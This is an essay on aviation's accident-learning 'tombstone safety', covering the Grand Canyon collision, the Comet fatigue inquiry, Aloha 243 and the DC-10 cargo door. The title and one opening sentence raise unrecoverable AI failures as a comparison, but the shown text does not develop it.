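# Tombstone safety: how aviation learned from fatal crashes, and what follows if an AI failure cannot be recovered from

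## What tombstone safety is and how a crash leads to a change

Tombstone safety is the pattern in which an industry or its regulator corrects a hazard only after people have died from it. The term comes from American aviation, where critics of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, use it to accuse the agency of waiting for deaths before it acts. Pilots describe the same history with less blame when they say that regulations are "written in blood". AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* repeats the saying and adds that the bodies usually come before the rules.

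Tombstone safety works through an accident-learning loop. An aircraft crashes, investigators establish why and recommend a change, and a manufacturer or regulator makes it. The fleet then keeps flying until another accident exposes another fault. This process is part of the reason airline flying is as safe as it is. It is disputed whether AI developers could rely on the same process, because some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable AI system could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to correct the fault.

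Aviation specialists call a crash "survivable" if the people on board could have lived through it, whether or not they did. Lester Reingold, writing in the Washington Monthly in 1979, gave the example of a Lockheed Constellation that crashed in Virginia in 1961. All 79 people aboard survived the impact, but 77 died of carbon monoxide poisoning within minutes. The comparison with AI depends instead on whether a failure is recoverable, meaning that people can still investigate it and change what needs changing. A crash that kills everyone aboard is recoverable in this sense, because the investigators, the regulator and the rest of the fleet are still there. An unrecoverable failure leaves no one alive to correct the cause, or no one with the power to do it. People could survive such a failure, and even understand exactly what went wrong, but be unable to fix it.

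### Where the phrase comes from

The earliest use of "tombstone agency" that Popik's *Tombstone Agency* quotes is from 1977, and it referred to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, rather than the FAA. James B. King, who had recently joined the NTSB, told a Massachusetts newspaper that he had wondered whether it "really has to be a tombstone agency" and wait for an accident.

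Two years later Reingold used a similar phrase for the FAA's method, calling it the "blood-on-the-runway" approach, in which needed changes come only after a disaster has brought publicity and political pressure. One of his examples was a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are flying too low. By one estimate of the time, half the world's crashes happened when crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. The NTSB urged the FAA more than once to require the device, and did so again in 1973. The FAA answered that the system was not yet perfected, would cost $11,000 per aircraft and needed further study. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. The FAA adopted the rule two weeks later, but pressure from the airlines then delayed the compliance deadline by two years.

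The phrase became famous after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed into the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, killing 110 people. Six weeks later Mary Schiavo, Inspector General of the Department of Transportation (who audits the department's agencies, including the FAA), testified under oath to Congress. According to the transcript, the U.S. House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996), she said the FAA had earned the nickname "The Tombstone Agency" because "they wait for major loss of life before they will make a safety change". She said she had not invented the name, which had been around for several administrations. When her office reported a problem, she testified, FAA officials would reply that safety had not suffered, or that there had never been a major crash. She doubted that money was the problem, since the agency had carried out almost 5,000 inspections of ValuJet before the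 accident. She partly blamed the "dual mandate", the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Bud Shuster, who chaired the full committee, thought this was a distraction, because the same law had made safety the agency's prime mission for decades. Congress dropped the promotional duty later that year.

David Hinson, the head of the FAA, defended the agency by citing its safety record. He told the subcommittee that when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, there was a fatal accident about every 860,000 departures, and 17 years later there was one about every 1.82 million, while passenger numbers had more than doubled. The figures are good evidence that flying was not getting more dangerous, but they don't answer Schiavo's criticism, because an agency that acted only after crashes, but acted well each time, could produce the same improvement.

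Hinson also saw no apparent link between the accident and ValuJet's breaches of the regulations. The suspected cause was oxygen generators that had been loaded into the hold without being marked as hazardous. He had a point against critics who blamed the airline's general record, but the NTSB's final report in 1997 gave Schiavo's charge stronger support. It listed among the causes the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, protections the board had sought after a cargo fire in 1988. Nader, in *FAA Recommendations*, accused reporters of a "tombstone mentality" of their own because they took an interest in the FAA's oversight only after people had died.

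Whether the nickname is fair depends on what people knew before the crash. Sometimes a crash is the first evidence that a hazard is serious, as when metal fatigue broke up the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1954. The regulator deserves little blame in such cases. Before the Dulles crash, however, the FAA knew about the hazard and the remedy, and had a written recommendation. The nickname is fair in cases like Dulles, though the two kinds of case look alike from a distance because in both a new rule follows deaths.

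### The investigation

Investigators, manufacturers and the regulator share the work of turning a crash into a safety change, and an airline usually doesn't have to make the change until the regulator acts. In the United States, they divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Who acts | What they produce | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | NTSB | Final report with a finding of cause | No |
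| Recommendation | NTSB | Safety recommendation | No, though the FAA must reply |
| Manufacturer's fix | Manufacturer | Service bulletin | Not by itself |
| Mandatory fix | FAA | Airworthiness directive | Yes, operators of the affected aircraft |
| Halt to flying | FAA | Grounding order | Yes |
| New standard | FAA, sometimes Congress | Regulation or statute | Yes, those within its scope |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, sets the international rules for the first stage. Its *Annex 13* (2024) to the 1944 Chicago Convention requires the country where an aircraft crashes to open an investigation, though that country may delegate the work. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative. NTSB staff therefore take part in investigations of American-built airliners all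 over the world, and what they learn reaches the regulator that approved the design.

The sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and expressly not to apportion blame. The investigating body must therefore be independent of the aviation authorities, whose own conduct may be at issue, work separately from any court case, and have unrestricted access to the evidence. Cockpit voice recordings and witness statements may be shared outside the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. This restriction exists because people who expect their words to be used against them will stop talking to investigators.

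Setting blame aside also widens what investigators accept as an explanation. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor includes any condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Reingold described an Eastern Airlines DC-9 that crashed on approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, because the pilot was flying too low. This was at least partly because of an altimeter that crews could easily misread, which had played a part in several other crashes and was still in wide use. An inquiry into guilt could have stopped at the pilot's error, but replacing an instrument across a fleet does more to make later flights safer than punishing one pilot.

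Countries must also investigate a serious incident, one in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". A serious incident may turn out to be a precursor, an earlier event with the same cause as a later disaster but less harm or none. In 1972, a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and landed safely. Two years later, the same failure killed 346 people near Paris.

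A preliminary report should appear within 30 days and a final one within 12 months, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation. If the final report is late, investigators must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash.

Compliance is uneven, because ICAO depends on its member states. A government can depart from almost any provision of the annex by notifying ICAO, but after a fatal accident it must still hold an inquiry, admit observers from the country of registration and send that country the findings. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, parallel criminal proceedings are the most common reason for late or missing final reports. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some governments had delayed or prevented reports by ending investigations or handing them to other bodies, and it amended the annex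 in response. The amendment applies from November 2028 and includes voluntary measures that governments with a conflict of interest can take to restore confidence, such as delegating the inquiry to another country or inviting outside observers.

### The recommendation

A safety recommendation is an investigator's proposal for a change. According to *What is a Safety Recommendation* (2018), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the recipient does not have to act on it but must by law reply within 90 days with a plan or with reasons for doing nothing. ICAO sets the same deadline for recommendations that one country sends to another. The AAIB then grades the reply as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate, but the promised work may still not be done even when the reply is graded adequate. Many improvements never appear in the count of recommendations, because the AAIB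 prefers to raise a problem during the investigation and have the manufacturer or airline deal with it straight away.

The NTSB also has no legal authority over the industry or the FAA. "We regulate by raised eyebrows," its vice chairman, Elwood Driver, told Reingold. This limit is deliberate, because investigators who could also issue orders would eventually have to investigate whether their own orders had been good enough. Congress created the board in 1966 and made it fully independent in 1974, after reports that the Nixon White House had tried to bring it under control.

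Reingold's figures from the 1970s show how much this slows change. The NTSB judged that 72 per cent of all its recommendations since 1967 had led to acceptable action by the FAA. But of the 71 aviation recommendations it issued in 1977, 56 were still waiting for FAA action halfway through 1978. Some of those were only six months old, so the second figure is better evidence of delay than of refusal. Delay matters because the aircraft in question usually keep flying while the agencies correspond.

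### Bulletins, directives and rules

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the regulator must approve its design, a process called type certification. If a fault is found later, the manufacturer normally issues a service bulletin, which contains instructions for operators to inspect or modify a part. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best and can issue a bulletin quickly. But a bulletin alone does not oblige an airline to do the work, and an airline that is busy or short of money may put it off.

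An airworthiness directive is the regulator's legal order to inspect, modify or restrict aircraft already in service, and an operator that ignores it may not fly the aircraft. Often a directive makes an existing service bulletin compulsory and sets a deadline. The FAA can issue one within days if the danger is urgent. An FAA directive binds only aircraft registered in the United States, though other countries' regulators usually adopt directives from the authority that certified the design. If no inspection or restriction would make an aircraft safe enough to fly until it is fixed, the regulator can ground every aircraft of that design.

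A new rule can go beyond repairing one aircraft type and change the requirements for every future design, or what every airline must carry, teach or check. It also takes far longer, because the FAA has to publish a proposal, take comments and normally weigh costs against benefits. Reingold cited a 1975 finding by Congress's audit office that final rules came an average of 24 months after the rulemaking was approved, and that some took more than five years.

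Even then, the rule may not apply to the aircraft that prompted it, because new design standards often cover only new designs and airliners stay in service for decades. The National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, which reviewed the FAA's certification work in the late 1990s, pointed out that nearly all the aircraft of the following ten years already existed or would follow designs the FAA had already approved. It recommended that the agency put more of its staff and money into aircraft in service, and observed that this work had often led to better certification standards for new designs.

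### From a collision to a statute: the Grand Canyon, 1956

Such a sequence led to the creation of the FAA itself. On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7, both flying from Los Angeles, collided over the Grand Canyon. All 128 people aboard died. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents at the time, had no survivors or flight recorders to work with, so it reconstructed the collision from marks on the wreckage. It concluded in 1957 that the pilots had not seen each other in time. Both crews were flying outside controlled airspace, where the rules made pilots responsible for looking out for other traffic and controllers had no duty to keep aircraft apart.

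Congress voted money for radar and more controllers, but authority over the airspace remained split between civil and military bodies. In the spring of 1958, military jets struck two airliners, one near Las Vegas and one over Maryland. Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act, which President Eisenhower signed that August, almost 26 months after the collision over the canyon. The Act set up the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called, and gave it control of the airspace for both civil and military flights. The Act also moved the power to write safety rules to the new agency from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept the investigations until the NTSB took them over in 1967.

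## Finding the cause: the Comet and later fatigue failures

The accident-learning loop can correct a fault only after investigators find it. In March 1954 the British authorities let the de Havilland Comet return to service without knowing why one had broken up over the Mediterranean, and 16 days later another broke up in much the same way. That summer, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Regulators have since changed the fatigue rules several times, usually after a failure the existing rules did not cover.

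### How metal fatigue works

Metal that can hold a large steady load may still break under a smaller one that is applied and removed enough times, which engineers call fatigue. The closer each load brings the metal to its breaking point, the fewer repetitions it survives. Steel can generally survive any number of repetitions if the load is small enough, but aluminium alloys generally can't, so every flight uses up some of the life of an aircraft's aluminium skin.

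Each flight puts an airliner's cabin through one large loading cycle. The air inside stays at a breathable pressure while the air outside thins, so the skin stretches during the climb and relaxes during the descent. The load has to pass around openings such as windows and hatches, which raises the stress (force per unit area) at their edges, especially at tight corners, an effect called stress concentration. A rivet hole near a window corner raises the stress further, and fatigue cracks tend to start in such places.

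Fatigue life also varies widely between parts built to the same drawing, because the metal is slightly thinner in one or a hole slightly rougher in another. Engineers call this variation scatter. Under high stress, the longest-lived of a set of nominally identical structures can last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). A test on one specimen therefore can't show how soon the weakest aircraft in a fleet will fail.

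The Comet's designers already knew about metal fatigue. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, traces the first article on the subject to 1837. Nevil Shute had written a novel, *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the Crown's lawyer cited the novel when he opened the inquiry. But engineers had worried about fatigue in wings, and had badly underestimated how quickly it could destroy a pressurised cabin.

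### Calcutta, Elba and the return to service

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners then flew, so the pressure difference across its cabin walls was about 50 per cent greater than usual. British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began flying passengers on it on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, and all 43 people aboard died.

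Within the month, an Indian court of inquiry concluded that severe gusts, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in the storm, had overstressed the structure. The court also asked for closer examination of the wreckage to find out which part had failed first, according to the FAA's online case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the later British inquiry, saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian court, and the storm remains the official cause.

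On 10 January 1954, a Comet left Rome for London in good weather. It was climbing through about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba when a radio message from its crew stopped in mid-sentence. All 35 people aboard died. BOAC voluntarily suspended its Comet services, while the minister responsible for aviation left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force.

A committee under Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, then listed everything that might have gone wrong, including vibration in the control surfaces, gusts, faults in the flying controls, engine fire, failure of the window panels and fatigue in the wings. Fatigue seemed much more likely in the wings than in the cabin, because gusts load the wings many times in a flight, and a test wing had recently cracked after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours. De Havilland's engineers had ruled out cabin fatigue because a test section had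 survived 18,000 pressurisations.

When the committee finished, it still thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers modified the fleet to address every item on the list. They put steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke loose, though no blade in that type of engine had ever failed. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board (ARB), which set British airworthiness requirements, told the minister that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested".

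The minister also consulted the Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body. Its chairman, Sir Frederick Bowhill, wrote on 5 March that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash, and that the Elba and Calcutta crashes might have the same cause. He still recommended a return to normal service, arguing that everything humanly possible had been done. The Comets flew again from 23 March.

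At that point the navy was still lifting wreckage off the sea bed near Elba. The middle of the wing reached the investigators on 5 April and the front of the cabin on 15 April. On 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples as it approached the top of its climb to 35,000 feet, and all 21 people aboard died. BOAC stopped flying Comets at once, and the minister withdrew the certificate within four days.

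The long list of modifications had reassured both boards, but the changes could protect passengers only if one of them addressed the real cause. Waiting for the wreckage would have been safer, but in March nobody expected the navy to recover nearly as much of the aircraft as the 70 per cent it eventually brought up.

### The water tank and the wreckage

The government now gave the whole problem to Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the state research centre at Farnborough. His staff noticed that both aircraft had broken up near the top of the climb, and that the modifications after Elba seemed to rule out many other explanations. On 18 April Hall decided to repeatedly pressurise an entire Comet cabin.

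His team used water because compressed air stores a great deal of energy. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a split does little further damage. The team also submerged the cabin so that the water outside balanced the weight of the water inside.

They chose G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and built a 112-foot steel tank around its fuselage, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. Pumps raised the cabin pressure while jacks flexed the wings to imitate gusts. Time reported that a three-hour flight took five minutes in the tank. About every thousand simulated flights, the team raised the pressure to a third above normal as a check.

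In late June, after 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window in an escape hatch. It failed during one of the higher-pressure checks, but algae in the water had stained the crack, which showed that it had already been open for several cycles. Cohen accepted that normal pressure would soon have had the same effect. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, thought that aircraft in service would fail sooner, because the tank didn't reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. He suggested that the total of 3,060 flights might be equivalent to about 2,500 in service.

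The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Walter Tye, the ARB's chief technical officer, doubted that fatigue could account for both. He thought two failures at around 1,000 flights were improbable if 3,000 was a fair average life. The figures did not surprise Walker, because the longest life was just over three times the shortest, well within normal scatter. The three results were therefore compatible with fatigue, but three aircraft are too few to establish it. Tye could not suggest another cause, however, and he agreed that fatigue would become the most probable explanation if the investigators could eliminate all the others.

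Ruling out causes depended largely on the wreckage. RAE staff built wooden model Comets that broke apart where they suspected the real one had, released them from a balloon and photographed the pieces as they fell. The models behaved as the damage to the real wreckage suggested. The staff also reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, which would lie further back along the flight path, so they asked for a wider search.

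In August they received a piece of the cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had trawled up. It contained two small windows over the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. Examiners found signs of fatigue on the edge of a bolt hole at a corner of the rear window. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit the wings while they were still whole. The cabin had therefore burst before the wings broke off and before the fire began, which ruled out the Abell committee's preferred theory.

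One witness, Bruno Jablonsky, blamed the adhesive that bonded stiffening strips to the cabin skin, which he argued had been weakened by rapid temperature changes. Cohen rejected this. De Havilland had used the same adhesive in other aircraft without trouble, and the loosened strips in the wreckage were to be expected after the fuselage hit the sea at high speed.

### Why the maker's own test had misled it

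De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin more severely than any country's rules required. The normal pressure difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi). British rules required a test at a third above normal pressure and a design that could withstand twice normal pressure. De Havilland tested the cabin to twice normal pressure and designed it to withstand two and a half times. The company and the ARB both believed that a cabin that came through such a test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

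By 1953 officials were drafting requirements for fatigue tests on pressure cabins, and de Havilland decided to test the Comet's. It pressurised the front section of cabin from the earlier tests about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at a window corner. The company intended a cabin to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

| Cabin | Highest test pressure | Pressurisations before failure |
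|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 16.5 psi | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 11 psi | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | 11 psi | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | 11 psi | 900 |

The high test pressure had lengthened the test section's life. RAE measurements put the stress at the edge of G-ALYU's window at about 43,000 psi in normal flight. Doubling the cabin pressure should have doubled that to 86,000 psi, yet the alloy breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland doubted the RAE's figure because its own test section had survived double pressure. But aluminium alloy stretches when the stress gets too high in one small area, and the metal around it takes up more of the load.

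This stretching was permanent, so when the test crew released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size and squeezed the enlarged metal at the corner. Each later normal pressurisation had to undo this squeeze before it could pull the corner apart, so the peak stress was lower than in a new Comet. The FAA calls the process cold-working and blames it on the decision to use one specimen for both tests. No Comet in airline service had gone through the double-pressure test, so none had this protection.

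Cohen thought that this was only part of the explanation. The test section was only 26 feet long, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end. Some of the important windows were close enough to the bulkhead for it to have changed the stress around them. Scatter in fatigue life was another problem. If fatigue life varied by a factor of nine and the test section happened to be the strongest, the weakest cabin in the fleet might have lasted only 2,000 flights. The ARB's draft rule of June 1953 allowed for scatter by setting the test pressure above the normal one, but de Havilland ran its 16,000 cycles at roughly normal pressure.

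R. H. T. Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, had known that the earlier overloading might lengthen the specimen's life. He relied on the result because it far exceeded anything the fleet had flown. Cohen thought this reasonable given what was known at the time, and he cleared everyone of negligence. That seems generous, because Harper did not know by how much the test might overstate the specimen's life, and his safety margin came from the same test.

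The popular explanation of the crashes, that the Comet's square windows cracked at the corners, is only partly right. The corners did matter, but Aerossurance points out that no square passenger window is known to have started either crash. The Elba aircraft failed at an aerial window in the roof, and G-ALYU at an escape hatch. Nobody knows where the Naples failure began, because most of that aircraft lay under about 3,300 feet of water.

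The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives the fundamental cause as too much stress around the corners of windows "and other cut-outs". A metallurgist told the inquiry that it mattered little which speck had started the crack, because the metal was ready to fail in several places. He advised lowering the stress in general. De Havilland therefore planned a thicker skin as well as redesigned openings, since new passenger windows alone would not have changed the roof and hatches.

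### The flight recorder and the unused cabin

The Comet crashes also led to the cockpit voice recorder. David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, took part in Australian discussions of why Comets were crashing. He had recently seen a pocket dictation machine at a trade fair, and realised that a recorder running in the cockpit would give investigators far more evidence if it survived the crash. He proposed such a recorder in 1954 and later built a prototype that stored four hours of speech and instrument readings on steel wire.

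Australian officials showed little interest at first. In 1958 Robert Hardingham, who ran the ARB, saw the device on a visit to Melbourne and had Warren demonstrate it in Britain. Australia became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders, but only after an airliner crashed near Mackay, Queensland, in 1960 and killed 29 people. A recorder might not have solved the Comet case, since the Elba crew seem to have had no warning. Recorders have been far more useful in accidents that develop over several minutes, where the crew's words and actions help explain what happened.

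Testing changed more quickly. In November 1954, before the inquiry had finished, the Crown's lawyer announced that the ARB would want two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. In July 1956, new British requirements called for fatigue tests on "a complete pressure cabin which has not been used previously for strength test work". Both conditions came directly from de Havilland's mistakes, because its specimen had been incomplete and already used for strength tests.

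De Havilland shared what it had learned with other manufacturers but lost its commercial lead. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed within weeks.

### From safe life to damage tolerance

De Havilland had designed the Comet on the safe-life principle. The manufacturer estimates how many flights a part can make before fatigue becomes a danger, and the operator repairs or replaces it by then. The method depends on the estimate being right for every aircraft in the fleet. If a crack appears early, the design may not stop it from spreading.

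Boeing and others took a different approach, called fail-safe design. They built critical structures so that if one part broke, others could carry its load, and they added barriers to stop or divert cracks. This makes an aircraft heavier and more complicated, but no one has to predict exactly when a part will fail, as long as someone notices after it does.

On 14 May 1977 a Dan-Air Boeing 707 carrying cargo lost its right-hand tailplane as it came in to land at Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people aboard died. The FAA lists the crash among the fatigue accidents that followed the Comet. A crack had grown through the upper part of the tailplane's rear spar, one of its main beams. Boeing had intended the rest of the spar to carry the load until an inspector found the damage. It did so for a time, but the routine inspections were not thorough enough to find the crack, and the rest of the spar failed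 too.

The remedy was damage tolerance, which the FAA wrote into its standards for new designs in 1978. The US Air Force had already moved in this direction after one of its F-111s lost a wing in 1969, so Lusaka was not the only reason for the change. Under damage tolerance, engineers assume that cracks will occur. They work out how many flights a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can reliably find to the largest size the structure can bear, and they schedule several inspections within that period. If the growth takes 12,000 flights, for instance, an inspection every 4,000 gives about three chances to catch it.

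This works well for one crack that grows at a known rate, but it is less reliable when many small cracks start close together, because they can join into a long crack almost at once. Under the 1978 rule, manufacturers had to consider damage at several sites only where they had reason to expect it. The FAA also extended the new kind of inspection to older airliners, but Boeing left much of the fuselage skin out of the 737's programme because it expected any failure there to be obvious and harmless.

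### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, and 65 people were injured. The pilots landed the plane with rows of passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) drew on the NTSB's investigation to explain why this astonished engineers. Boeing had divided the 737's skin into panels 10 inches square, with reinforcing bands called tear straps between them. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised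 half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it had designed the aircraft for, and no major cracks appeared.

The Aloha aircraft had been flying since 1969 and had made nearly 90,000 flights, many of them short hops through warm, salty air. Boeing had glued and riveted its skin panels together where they overlapped, but on early 737s the glue often bonded badly. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, and the corrosion forced the panels apart and put extra load on the rivets. Small cracks then grew from a row of rivet holes and joined into a single crack more than 40 inches long, which the tear straps failed to stop. Engineers had known about such rows of cracks, called multiple site damage, but had assumed that no crack could grow that long between inspections.

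Downer credits the Aloha accident with moving maintenance from safe life towards damage tolerance. That change had applied to new American designs for ten years, but the 737 dated from the 1960s. The accident also showed that damage tolerance had a gap. The FAA has since tried to close it with rules on widespread fatigue damage, meaning cracks at so many places that the structure can no longer carry the loads it was designed for. From 1998 the agency required full-scale test evidence that new designs would not reach this state within their intended life.

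In 2010, 22 years after the accident, the FAA extended the principle to many airliners already in service. Manufacturers must now set a limit, in flights or hours, on what their evidence covers, and airlines may not fly the aircraft beyond it. In effect, the FAA brought back the safe life, but applied it to the whole aircraft and kept the inspections.

### Was Aloha an epistemic accident?

Downer argues that some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job well. He calls an accident epistemic when it results from a technical belief that people had good reasons to hold but that turns out to be false. He contrasts this with the "normal accident" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several trivial faults combine by chance in a complicated system. Engineers learn little from a normal accident, because the exact combination will probably never occur again. An epistemic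 accident is likely to recur in every aircraft built on the same belief, so they can learn a great deal from it. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs, where engineers have less experience.

Much of his argument concerns tests. No laboratory can reproduce everything that happens to an aircraft in service, so engineers have to use their existing theory to choose which conditions matter. If the theory is wrong, the test may leave out the condition that would have exposed the mistake. Boeing believed that fuselage fatigue depended on the number of pressurisations, so it counted those and did not test the effects of bad glue and 19 years of sea air.

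De Havilland's 1953 test went wrong in a similar way. Both companies tested a specimen that, for reasons they thought unimportant, was in better condition than the aircraft in service. The British rule of 1956 dealt with cabins strengthened by overpressure but could not deal with those that age and corrosion would weaken.

Elba fits Downer's definition well, because de Havilland and the regulator both trusted the strength test and had reasons to. Naples fits less well. De Havilland's engineers still trusted the cabin, but the Air Safety Board knowingly took a risk, since it had already put in writing that it did not know why the Elba aircraft had crashed.

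The case for Aloha is that hardly anyone expected a row of tiny cracks to defeat the tear straps, and Boeing's tests seemed to confirm that it wouldn't. Downer says engineers could look straight at such cracks without understanding what they meant, and the warning signs became clear only in hindsight. He admits that others may interpret the accident differently, but says his general argument doesn't depend on this example.

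The NTSB interpreted the accident differently. Its main finding was that Aloha's maintenance programme had failed to detect serious disbonding and fatigue damage. A passenger told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Downer answers in a footnote that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, that Aloha said it had complied with the FAA's requirements, and that few if any penalties followed. He also suggests that any airline's maintenance would look untidy if examined that closely.

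His reply may clear the airline of unusual carelessness, but it does not account for what Boeing and the FAA already knew. Boeing had found problems with the glued joints by the early 1970s, changed the way it made them, and issued a service bulletin. In 1987 it advised airlines to inspect all the overlapping joints on the affected aircraft for cracks. The FAA then issued an airworthiness directive that required the inspection only for the joints along the top of the fuselage. The NTSB found that the Aloha failure began at a joint lower down, and it listed the directive's narrow scope as a contributing factor.

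So the hazard was known, and Downer is right only that its severity was not. The mistaken belief in the tear straps probably also made the poor inspections more likely, because an airline or regulator that expects a missed crack to cause nothing worse than a gentle loss of pressure has less reason to look for every one. Still, carrying out the inspections that Boeing had recommended the year before would have been enough to find the cracks, even if nobody understood how they would join up.

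## Making the fix mandatory: the DC-10 cargo door

Before the Aloha accident, the FAA had made part of Boeing's advice compulsory, but it made nothing compulsory for the rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 until after a fatal crash. One of these doors had blown off over Windsor, Ontario, on 12 June 1972, without killing anyone. By 6 July, the NTSB had worked out how it happened and recommended two changes to the aircraft. The FAA issued its first directive on the door 20 months later, three days after a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing 346 people.

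### How the door could look locked

Many aircraft doors open inwards, so the pressure in the cabin holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so only the latches held them shut against the pressure.

To close the rear door, a ramp worker pressed a switch, and an electric motor extended a rod called an actuator. The rod turned a tube in the door, which swung four hooked latches around rollers on the sill. At full extension, the linkage went slightly past its dead centre, like the brace of a folding table leg locking into place. Cabin pressure then pushed the linkage against a stop and could not open the latches. The mechanism was irreversible only once it had passed that point, according to a retrospective on the Paris crash by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. If the rod stopped short, the pressure pushed the latches back towards open, and two bolts that fixed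 the actuator to the door had to take the load.

The worker then pulled down a handle on the outside of the door. This slid a lock pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. A latch that had not closed fully would block its pin, which should have kept the handle up and the vent door open. Air would then have escaped through the vent door, preventing the aircraft from building up enough pressure to force the cargo door open.

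A stowed handle, a closed vent door and an unlit cockpit light all indicated that the door was locked, but all three depended on the same linkage, which could bend. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973), McDonnell Douglas found in tests that about 120 pounds of force would stow the handle and close the vent door without engaging the pins. The bending could also turn off the cockpit light, because its switch needed less than an eighth of an inch of movement.

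Losing the door was so dangerous because the cabin floor could not hold back the cabin pressure by itself. In normal flight the hold and the cabin are at the same pressure, so the floor has to carry only people, seats and fittings. A floor strong enough to withstand the cabin pressure would have been too heavy to be economical, according to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry on the aircraft and the ethics of its design. When the door came off, the air in the hold rushed out and the air in the cabin pressed down on the floor. McDonnell Douglas estimated that the two actuator bolts at Windsor would have failed at a pressure difference of about 4.5 psi, or nearly 650 pounds per square foot.

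The DC-10's other cargo holds had vents that let cabin air through to relieve pressure on the floor, but the rear hold had none. The floor beams above the rear hold carried the cables from the cockpit to the tail engine and the tail's control surfaces. McDonnell Douglas had built much duplication into these controls, but a collapsing floor could damage a cable and its duplicate together.

### Windsor

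Three airlines had told McDonnell Douglas before the Windsor accident that the latch motors sometimes failed. On 30 May 1972 the company issued Service Bulletin 52-27, which recommended thicker wiring so that the motors would get enough voltage. The company gave flight delays as the reason, since workers had to latch the doors by hand when a motor failed. The change was not mandatory, and American Airlines had not yet made it on the DC-10 that landed at Detroit 13 days later as Flight 96.

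In Detroit, the ramp worker closed the rear door electrically, listened for the motor to stop and tried the handle. It would not go down, so he forced it with his knee. This left the vent door slightly crooked, and he pointed it out to a mechanic, who cleared the aircraft to leave. The latches were about three-sixteenths of an inch short of closed. The flight engineer said afterwards that the warning light never came on.

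Five minutes after take-off, at about 11,750 feet, the bolts gave way and the door blew open and broke off. The floor of a lounge at the back of the cabin sank into the hold. Dust flew into the pilots' faces, the rudder pedals jammed hard over and the throttles moved back by themselves. Captain Bryce McCormick, who had only 56 hours' experience on the DC-10, thought the plane had hit another aircraft. He had no rudder, no control of the tail engine and very little movement in the elevators, which raise and lower the nose. He flew back to Detroit using the two wing engines to help hold the nose up. The aircraft landed fast and ran off the side of the runway, and the first officer steered it back with reverse thrust.

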